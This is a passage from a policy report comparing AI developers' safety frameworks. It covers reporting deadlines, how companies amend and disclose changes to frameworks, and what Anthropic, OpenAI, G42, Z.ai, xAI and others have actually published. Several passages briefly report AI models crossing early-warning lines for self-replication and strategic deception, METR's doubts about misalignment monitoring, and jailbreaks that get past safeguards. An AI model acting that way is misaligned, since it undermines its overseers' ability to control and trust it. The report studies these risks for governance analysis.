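| Brussels | Updated Model Report to the AI Office, with no fixed day | AI Office by day 10 |
| Seoul | No dated report | No dated report, though the ministry could investigate despite the grace period |
| Abu Dhabi | No report under AI law | No report under AI law |
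| Beijing | Authorities, promptly | Authorities, promptly |

From January 2027, the company would also have to report to New York and Illinois by day 3 in the second case. If three people had died instead of 60, it would still have to report to the AI Office by day 10. It would be uncertain whether any of the three US states required a report, because their definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

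Day 0 is the day the developer finds out about the case, which could be long after the chatbot gave its answer. A developer that rarely checks for misuse could therefore meet every deadline in the table and still report the case months after it happened.

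## Who can change a framework, and must the change be made public?

A company can drop a promise to publish test results or notify a government by amending its framework. All twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison provide for updates, but only some set out a procedure, while others contain only a prediction that the text will change.

An amendment procedure has five parts: who proposes a change, who approves it, what prompts a review, when the new text appears, and whether the company publishes its reasons and a list of the differences. The list is important because without it, a reader of Anthropic's 21-page policy would have to find the old version and compare the two to see that a promise had been removed.

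### How the procedures compare

For Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, the table uses the clauses METR collected in December 2025. Google DeepMind has since updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1.

| Document | Who proposes | Who approves | When the company reviews it | When the new text appears | Reasons and differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No fixed date | On or before the day it takes effect | Changelog of differences |
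| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not stated | Chief executive or a delegate | At least once a year | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Any of seven named officers or groups | Not stated | At least every 12 months | Not stated | Changelog with reasons within 30 days, for material updates |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Not stated | "Appropriate" governance bodies review it | At least once a year | Not stated | Not stated |
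| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Not stated | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews it | Every six months | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Not stated |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Not stated | Not stated | At least once a year | Not stated | Not stated |
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | Frontier AI Governance Board | Executive Leadership Committee | Yearly outside review, with more frequent internal ones | Not stated | Not stated |
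| NAVER, AI Safety Framework 2.0 | Not stated | Not stated | Continuously | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic divides the power to change its framework most clearly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can propose a change, but the board must approve it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must be consulted but cannot veto the change, although it appoints board members.

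OpenAI gives its chief executive much more freedom over the Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a delegate decides. That person also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require its approval beforehand.

OpenAI's legal department is in charge of updates to the company's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. The phrase might mean that these bodies approve the changes, or only that they are told about them.

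Microsoft has the most frequent fixed review, with an "explicit discussion" every six months of how its framework may need to improve. It acknowledges that progress in testing may make some existing requirements unnecessary. It has to publish updates only "where appropriate", so it could arguably change the framework without announcing it.

G42's rules on who proposes and approves a change are more complete than those of most American companies. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of four G42 managers, including the general counsel, so it is less independent than its name suggests. More unusually, G42 promises a yearly outside review of whether the framework is adequate, including a comparison of G42's practices with industry standards.

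G42 must also amend its framework when a model reaches a capability threshold, and define a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards. Most companies' update clauses leave open whether the rules will get stricter or looser. Magic, an American coding company, expressly allows loosening. It may raise its threshold if public evidence emerges that more capable models are safe to spread freely, but only with board approval and input from outside advisers.

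In version 2.0 of its framework, NAVER (2026) promises to keep refining the text but doesn't say who proposes or approves changes. The board of directors makes the final decisions on safety matters the framework covers, so a major amendment probably goes to the board.

The framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI doesn't belong in the table because updating it changes the advice to Chinese developers but not what any of them has promised.

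### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". Each framework must also describe what triggers an update. If a developer makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. The law doesn't require a list of changes or board approval, and it doesn't stop a developer from weakening its promises.

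The 30-day deadline is also of limited use because it starts only when the change is made. Suppose a rule in a developer's framework would block the release of a new model. The developer could delete the rule on 1 March and release the model on 2 March. It would have to publish a transparency report on the model by then, but it could wait until 31 March to publish the new framework and explain why it deleted the rule.

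The EU Code of Practice requires more detail. For any update, material or not, the developer must write a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. The developer must also assess the framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate or isn't being followed.

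The code also requires the framework to remain "at least state-of-the-art", so a company that deleted a safeguard its competitors still used would need to explain why. That explanation might stay private, because only the EU's AI Office is guaranteed to receive the updated framework.

Several of the companies' promises add little to these rules:

- **OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework** takes its 30-day deadline from California and its changelog from the EU code. OpenAI does add something by combining them. The EU code doesn't guarantee that the public will see the changelog, and California doesn't require one, but OpenAI promises to publish it.
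- **Google DeepMind's** grounds for an early review are nearly word for word those of the EU code. Its yearly promise is slightly stronger, since the framework "will be updated" each year, whereas the law requires only a review.
- **Amazon's** yearly review is now simply the Californian minimum.

Anthropic's promise to publish a new version of its framework by the day it takes effect goes beyond what the law requires. So do Microsoft's discussion every six months and G42's outside review.

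SB 53's rule on amendments probably doesn't cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because both companies wrote separate documents to comply with the law. Anthropic fills this gap with its own amendment clause. OpenAI's update clause for the Preparedness Framework doesn't commit the company to publishing a new version or listing what changed. OpenAI published the 2025 update with a changelog, but it could stop doing so without breaking that clause.

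### Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic published four versions of its policy before 2026 and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The changelog at the end of the policy is mostly detailed, and in it Anthropic is often frank about changes that make the rules less demanding.

In May 2025, for example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which was meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights. The standard already excluded theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

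Anthropic explained in the changelog that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without effective safeguards. It said this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, than from theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. Readers may find this unconvincing, but they can see what Anthropic gave up and why.

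The entry for version 3.3, from May 2026, is much less informative. In it, Anthropic says it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", which could describe almost any change. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the current text, a model crosses it if it could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapon needs to be only as damaging as COVID-19.

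The new threshold is therefore lower in one respect and probably higher in another, which readers could not learn from the changelog entry. A model that could help design a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 might meet only the new threshold, while a model that saved an expert team months of work but couldn't replace a top specialist might meet only the old one.

Readers can see what changed in a policy from a redline, a copy with the changes marked in the text, so they depend much less on the company's description of the changes. Anthropic (2026) links to redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 on its update page.

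Version 3.0 changed far more than the other versions, but it has no redline. Its changelog entry is two sentences and a link to an announcement, in which Anthropic (2026) offers to discuss "some of the thinking behind the changes".

Anthropic could have listed the promises it changed or dropped, even though a redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read. It provided such a list for version 2.0 in October 2024, which was also an extensive update. That changelog entry has eleven headings and includes unwelcome changes, such as a longer interval between rounds of testing and the removal of two kinds of attack from the basic security standard.

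Anthropic was open about the most important change in version 3.0. The introduction drops the idea that the company will keep its own risk acceptable whatever its competitors do, and explains why. Version 2.2 had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

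The brevity of the changelog entry matters more for smaller changes that the introduction doesn't mention, such as the removal of the promise to notify the US government. Anthropic also weakened the amendment clause. In version 2.2, it promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect", but the current version allows it to publish on the day they take effect. Outsiders are therefore no longer guaranteed advance notice, though one day makes little practical difference. None of the changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 mentions this change, so Anthropic probably made it in version 3.0.

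The entry for version 3.0 probably did not meet Anthropic's own standard. Version 2.2 required the company to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", and on a plain reading, a link to an announcement is not a record of the differences. Anthropic could argue that the link was enough.

### The change missing from OpenAI's changelog

OpenAI replaced its original 2023 Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. An appendix to the new framework lists twelve "key changes".

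Fortune (2025) reported criticism from Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models that a developer has trained further for a particular purpose). "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," Adler wrote on X. He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and pointed out that nobody had strictly required it to.

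None of the twelve entries mentions tests of fine-tuned models. A footnote on another page comes closest to stating the new position. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model it has already judged to be below the High threshold, the new version "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe it has become significantly more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likewise warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the appendix was incomplete and that readers shouldn't rely on it as a changelog.

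OpenAI has a partial defence, because a list of "key changes" doesn't claim to be complete. The list also includes reductions that critics could easily criticise. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, gave safety drills a lower priority, and stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks in the same way as biological ones. Disclosing these makes it less likely that OpenAI deliberately hid the change to fine-tuned models. Even so, a reader who relied on the list and missed the footnote wouldn't know about that change.

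CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, when asked to clarify the company's policies, pointed to passages in the new framework. According to those passages, the framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. The passages describe which models OpenAI now tests but don't explain why the change was missing from the list.

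Adler's fuller comments, also quoted by CyberScoop, are more moderate than "quietly reducing" suggests. He accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether these tests were necessary, and thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it without following it. He mainly wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from a commitment, which it could have done by adding a single line to the appendix.

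### The update that OpenAI expected

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level, the higher of the framework's two thresholds, and that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating two weeks later, before any rewrite of its April 2025 framework had appeared.

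OpenAI did not break a promise, since "we expect" is only a forecast. The yearly review doesn't guarantee an update either, because OpenAI only has to review the framework and "potentially" update it. Still, OpenAI evidently thought in 2025 that its rules for Critical models needed more work before such a model existed. The framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI had some rules for a model like Astra. But if the framework had also required an update before OpenAI continued to train a model that might be Critical, the rewrite would have come before the model.

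### What NAVER removed in 2026

NAVER's version 2.0 has no changelog, so to see what changed, readers have to compare it with the first framework, which NAVER (2024) posted on its website in August 2024.

| | First framework (2024) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI systems, especially language models | Services, which may combine several models |
| Loss of control | A named risk with its own assessment scale | Not mentioned |
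| Regular reviews | Every three months for frontier models, or sooner if performance increases sixfold | Evaluations before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
| Biochemical weapons | An example of misuse | Not mentioned |
| Response to the highest risk | "Do not deploy AI systems" | Impact assessment before launch and safety evaluations afterwards |

The first framework defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". To watch for it, NAVER sorted AI into three levels. "Hyperscale" systems needed no regular reviews, "frontier" systems needed one every three months, and NAVER would decide later what to do about "future" systems. NAVER proposed using the amount of computing as a rough measure of a system's capability.

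In version 2.0, NAVER says that it has built on the misuse risks in the earlier framework. It has dropped the loss-of-control risks, the scale and the three-monthly reviews without mentioning them, so someone who reads only version 2.0 would have no reason to suspect that they had existed.

The practical loss may be smaller than it looks, because NAVER described the three-monthly review only as a "goal". It also limited the reviews to systems with the highest capabilities available now or coming in the next few years. NAVER could have argued that its own HyperCLOVA X models were only hyperscale and so needed no regular reviews.

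The change in the bottom row of the table is probably more serious. Under the first framework, NAVER would not deploy a special-purpose system, such as one that could help make biochemical weapons, if it had a high need for safeguards. NAVER would deploy a general-purpose system with a high need for safeguards only after adding them. Version 2.0 still requires an assessment of the riskiest services before launch but no longer commits NAVER to withhold a service that fails.

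NAVER gives general reasons for the new approach: its services now combine several models, the same model can be riskier in one service than in another, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has taken effect. These are good reasons to add rules for services, but they don't explain why NAVER removed the rules for models, which it could have kept alongside the new ones. Under the Seoul commitments, NAVER had promised to publish updates with reasons if its approach changed, so it has kept that promise only in part.

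The history of NAVER's first framework is also slightly confusing. In a PDF of it, NAVER (2024) gives 17 June 2024 as the initial publication date but names the NAVER AI Safety Center, founded in March 2026, as the document's manager. NAVER must therefore have reissued the file at least 21 months after that publication date. The PDF ends with a section on future plans that isn't in the August 2024 web version, and NAVER doesn't state when it wrote that section. In Version 2.0, NAVER also calls the first framework a "Beta", a label that appears in neither copy.

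None of this looks ill-intentioned, and NAVER deserves credit for keeping the old text available. But outsiders can't tell exactly which wording applied when. NAVER could fix this with very little effort by giving each change a version number and a date, as the EU code requires of its signatories.

### Should frameworks be easy to change?

Companies have good reasons to want frameworks they can revise. Dangerous-capability testing is a young field, and a rule that seemed sensible when a company wrote it can turn out to waste time or measure the wrong thing. Anthropic, for example, used to have its board approve specific tests in advance, but stopped in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase.

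Anthropic's change to its testing interval shows why a company might need to revise its rules and why outsiders might distrust the revision. The first version of its policy required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and said the extra time had improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had forced teams to test often at the expense of quality.

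Doubling the deadline after missing it may well have been the right decision, but a company that found the safety rule inconvenient would do the same. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is true from the new rule alone. Anthropic's disclosure that it missed the deadline helps a great deal, because readers at least know that the company had a motive to relax the rule.

Critics' more basic objection to easy revision is that a company has the strongest motive to amend a safety promise when the promise is most valuable. This is when keeping it is expensive, for example because it would delay a model that a competitor is about to match. If management can amend the promise overnight, it may constrain the company only when the company would have acted safely anyway.

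Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the hardest case in this debate. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". A critic could reply that Anthropic abandoned its firmest promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. Supporters could answer that a company should change a rule it no longer believes in openly and early, rather than break it in the middle of a crisis.

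Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Karnofsky's point is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but a weaker one to the charge that revisable promises are worth little, and it may even support that second charge. If the company could always withdraw the commitment to pause, anyone who relied on it had less assurance than it appeared to give.

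If frameworks were very hard to amend, companies would probably promise less. A developer that could never change its testing interval would be unwise to promise one. Developers would also be slower to add safeguards against dangers they hadn't foreseen.

A better compromise would let companies change their frameworks but require notice. For instance, a developer could publish each amendment 30 days before it took effect and keep applying the old rules to any model it was already testing. None of the clauses in the table above includes either promise. Anthropic has a milder safeguard for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of safety goals. The company will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. The same commitment would be useful in the policy itself.

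Applying a notice period to every change would be simpler than exempting changes that make a framework stricter. The company would usually decide which changes qualified for the exemption, and Anthropic's revised weapons threshold shows that one amendment can be stricter in one respect and looser in another. A notice period could delay improvements to a framework as well as retreats, but a company could be allowed to adopt new safeguards in the meantime, since a framework rarely prevents a company from being more careful than it promised.

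## What have developers disclosed in practice?

Developers' disclosures don't closely match their commitments. Google DeepMind publishes detailed results from its tests of dangerous capabilities, although its framework doesn't commit it to doing so. xAI promised to share results and then released a model without publishing them. G42 has published the company-wide report it promised, but the report contains no test results for severe risks. Z.ai has no framework, yet it published its new model's scores on hacking tests before anyone could download the model.

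Disclosure still varies widely between countries. Apart from Z.ai's hacking scores, no developer in China, South Korea or the Gulf states appears to have published anything comparable to the dangerous-capability results in an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind system card.

### Company-wide reports from G42 and NAVER

G42 published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in October 2025. It reports, for example, that 92% of full-time employees had completed training on AI risks and ethics, and that a work programme for Emiratis had digitised more than 70,000 pages of Arabic text. None of the report's figures comes from a test of whether a G42 model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

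G42 spends less than a page on its frontier safety framework. It repeats there that it has capability thresholds, but doesn't disclose whether any of its models has come near one. It also describes three kinds of risk assessment, done before development, before deployment, and before G42 buys an AI product from another company. G42 explains the procedure in some detail (the checklist for purchases has more than forty questions) but doesn't include a completed assessment.

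G42 may well have had results it could have published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause under which G42 writes internal reports with detailed results of its capability evaluations at least once every six months. By October 2025, eight months after the framework came out, at least one such report should have existed.

A more charitable explanation is that serious testing had barely started. G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* schedules the first six months for setting up governance and defining capabilities. It schedules red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for the next six months.

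This explanation would not justify omitting results from a second report. G42 wrote in the first report that it intended to update and expand the document every year. In April 2026, its website still presented the 2025 edition, and no 2026 edition has surfaced since. G42 did not specify a publication month, so it could still publish a 2026 edition before the end of December.

Evidence of the outside reviews is also hard to find. G42's framework commits the company to one every year, but the October 2025 report still describes them in the future tense and doesn't name an auditor.

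When G42 (2025) announced its framework in February 2025, it also launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an "open evaluation platform" for measuring the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard would have given outsiders scores for two of the risks for which G42 has thresholds, but no scores from it appear to have been published. In the October report, G42 describes its evaluation work and lists leaderboards for medical models and Arabic text generation, but doesn't mention the X-Risks Leaderboard. G42 doesn't appear to have explained what happened to it.

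NAVER's publications are hard to use as evidence on severe risks. NAVER has no capability thresholds, so even a full table of results in its AI Safety Progress Report couldn't show how close a model had come to a level that NAVER considers dangerous. NAVER's 2024 technical report on its HyperCLOVA X models included safety tests, but these measured problems such as toxic and biased answers.

### Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3

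Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted time to test and strengthen its safety controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

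Z.ai also published scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in software, and ExploitBench tests whether it can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. The table gives Z.ai's own test results, as reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Model | Developer | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 84.5% | 54.4% |
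| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.6% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as the best American models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Its ExploitBench score was still more than double the 24.4% of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.ai had trained the new model to find vulnerabilities but reportedly hadn't intended such a large jump in its ability to exploit them. A government or software company would want to hear about a jump like this before the weights are public.

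eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) relays a comment from Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI that Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to justify a delay to its weights publicly on safety grounds. Z.ai also opened a website listing security flaws that its GLM models had found. Z.ai put the total at more than 2,400, including over 1,000 considered critical or high, according to Axios. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. A list like this is arguably better evidence of a model's abilities than a benchmark, because other people can check the flaws.

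Z.ai's disclosure had several gaps:

- **No threshold.** Z.ai didn't say what score would have made it wait longer than two weeks, or not release the weights at all.
- **No published findings from the partners.** Z.ai said that outsiders would test the model, but no report of what they found appears to have followed.
- **Only one kind of danger.** Neither benchmark shows whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.
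- **Late details on method.** Readers at the launch didn't have the notes they needed to interpret the scores.

Z.ai released the notes with the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model had unlimited time for each CyberGym task and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, without web access. A time limit might well lower a model's score.

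Z.ai also had a commercial reason to publish. High hacking scores are a warning, but they are also good advertising for a company that wants security researchers to use its models. A high score for helping novices make biological viruses would be much worse publicity, so Z.ai might not have been as open about one.

The two-week delay offered limited protection. It might be long enough for partners to fix some vulnerabilities, but not for everyone else to install the fixes. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

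Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so it must also publish an annual sustainability report. The stock exchange's rules for these reports cover subjects such as emissions, working conditions and product responsibility. They don't require tests of dangerous capabilities, so Z.ai could comply without disclosing anything more about GLM-5.3.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Other Chinese developers have published less about severe risks. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. This grade covers the tests companies have run on their current flagship models, not the tests they promise. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so Z.ai's grade doesn't reflect GLM-5.3.

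Chinese technical reports contain some safety results, mostly from tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. DeepSeek published results from such tests with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, included similar tests in its 2025 report on Kimi K2, with some prompts about chemical and biological weapons.

A refusal test can't replace a test of what the model can do. A model that refuses 99 of 100 requests for help with a dangerous virus is reassuring if people can use it only through the company's website. But if the company publishes the weights, a user can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the danger then depends on how much the model can help with such a virus. A capability test measures that, usually by getting past the refusals first.

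The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' propensity for misalignment, meaning their tendency to pursue aims their developer didn't intend. The institute's index doesn't cover Moonshot.

### When outsiders test the models

Much of what the public knows about severe risks from Chinese models comes from organisations that didn't build them. The broadest Chinese effort is from Shanghai AI Lab, which in July 2025 published tests of 18 Chinese and foreign models against the yellow lines (early warnings) and red lines in its own framework.

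| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Automated AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line |
| Strategic deception | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | The lab couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line |

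No model crossed a red line. The biology and chemistry result is the most worrying. It is also the least certain, because the lab said it could not conclude more without studying in more detail how an attack might unfold.

The lab's February 2026 update, by Liu and colleagues, added harder cyber scenarios and tested ways to reduce the risks it found. But it focused on five areas and left out biology and chemistry, so it didn't resolve the question the first round left open.

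Concordia AI runs a more regular check through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which launched in November 2025 with about 50 models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe. The platform covers risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and assesses both a model's dangerous abilities and how well its safeguards work.

Western governments also test Chinese models. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of GLM-5.2 on 17 July (NIST, 2026). It found that the model may be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, though people who run it themselves can still bypass its safeguards.

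In the same month, the US and UK institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choosing on the target. The most capable proprietary models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards switched off.

This result also helps in interpreting Z.ai's tests, where Kimi K3 got 32.2% on ExploitBench. The two set-ups may have differed, but the comparison suggests that a model can earn a respectable score without ever completing the most dangerous kind of attack. Readers therefore can't tell from GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% how often, if at all, that model could complete one.

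Outside tests have a clear advantage because the tester has no product to protect, but they don't make the developer more transparent. If Shanghai AI Lab finds that a DeepSeek model is good at deception, the public learns about the model but still doesn't know whether DeepSeek was aware of the problem, what it did about it, or why it released the model anyway.

Outsiders also test models later than developers do, because they usually have to wait until a model is available. NIST's evaluation of GLM-5.2 appeared the month after the model's release, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists, so their work doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. In both cases, the developer could disclose a dangerous result before anyone outside the company was exposed to the risk.

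### What US developers have published

Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results are a useful comparison with Z.ai's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises tests of one of Google DeepMind's models against two thresholds, one for attacking autonomously and one for helping human attackers. The model reached neither threshold but crossed an early-warning line for the second. The tests included hacking challenges at undergraduate, graduate and professional level, and eight challenges that measured skills such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection.

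A reader can tell from this information that the model wasn't yet dangerous by Google DeepMind's own standard but was getting close. Z.ai's two scores are higher and more recent, but a reader can't tell the same from them because Z.ai has no published standard.

Anthropic has gone further by letting an outside organisation, METR, review a section of its Risk Report and publish the results in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

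METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Such omissions are a serious problem for public disclosure in general, because readers usually can't tell whether the missing material would have changed their minds.

The episode also counts in Anthropic's favour, since the public knows about the problem only because Anthropic showed METR the withheld examples and METR could publish its criticism. Z.ai's security partners may have found equally awkward problems with GLM-5.3, but none have been made public.

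xAI is the clearest case of a US developer publishing late. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, even though, as Stelling and colleagues note, it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The card followed in August. For about six weeks, anyone could use one of the most capable models in the world while xAI's account of its dangerous capabilities was missing.

xAI's draft framework, from February 2025, included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and xAI removed the thresholds from the final version in August. Although a draft isn't a promise, xAI owes readers an explanation for dropping a limit just after exceeding it. Stelling and colleagues list xAI's changes among those made without clear justification. If xAI released a model like Grok 4 without a report today, it would probably violate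 California's SB 53, which requires a report by the day of deployment.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades disclosure

Two comparative studies have tried to score this uneven record. The Future of Life Institute's index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, reviewed the evidence and graded each company from A to F in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

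| Company | Based in | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | B+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | B- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States and UK | B- | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D | F | D- |
| xAI | United States | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | D- | F | F |
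| Mistral | France | D- | F | F |

The main divide in information sharing is between the top three companies and everyone else. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get the same grade as xAI, DeepSeek gets the same as Mistral, and Meta is only slightly ahead. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. That is true, but all the companies with good grades are in one region, and none of the three Chinese companies gets better than a D for information sharing.

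The information-sharing grade is also a rather blunt measure of whether a company publishes its test results. It combines ten indicators, and half of them concern voluntary initiatives:

- reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process for AI developers
- signing the EU Code of Practice
- keeping the Seoul commitments
- answering the institute's own survey
- endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence

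A company could refuse to endorse the statement and still publish every test it runs. The institute counts tests of dangerous capabilities under risk assessment, so readers interested in disclosure need to check both columns. The gap between the top three companies and the Chinese ones is wide in both.

The effect of the voluntary initiatives on the final grades is unclear, because each expert could weight the indicators differently and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The grades may be slightly unfair to Chinese companies, which have less reason than American ones to take part in G7 and EU schemes, but even a generous correction wouldn't raise a D to a B.

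The choice of companies is a bigger limitation. The index omits Moonshot and the only two non-Western companies with published frameworks, G42 and NAVER. All the non-Western companies it includes lack frameworks, so it is a poor basis for judging whether having one leads a non-Western company to disclose more.

### How the study of twelve frameworks scores disclosure

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, cover exactly the companies with frameworks, including G42 and NAVER. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scores higher than a clause that uses "may". They also published their reasons for all 780 scores.

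Anthropic's written framework scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. G42's, one of the two non-Western frameworks, came third with 24%, ahead of those from Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and Magic. NAVER's, the other non-Western framework, scored 10%, higher only than that of Canada's Cohere.

Three of the criteria concern transparency towards people outside the company.

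| Company | Public disclosure of risks | Description of governance | Sharing with industry and government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| G42 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% | 50% |

G42 and Anthropic each have a simple average of about 72% across the three. Much of G42's score comes from its clauses on sharing threat intelligence with other companies and giving "more detailed information" to the UAE government. The second clause names a recipient, which many frameworks don't, but the quoted wording doesn't specify which findings would require G42 to report.

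This score is surprisingly high for a company that has published no frontier test results. A score for promises is a poor guide to what a company actually discloses. Google DeepMind gets only 25% for public disclosure because its framework doesn't commit it to publishing system cards or test results, yet it has published detailed results. xAI gets 75% despite having released Grok 4 without a system card.

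Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They scored only the frameworks, not system cards or other publications, partly because including these would have favoured large companies, which publish much more. They also suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to write ambitious documents because they face less pressure to carry them out, which could well be true of G42.

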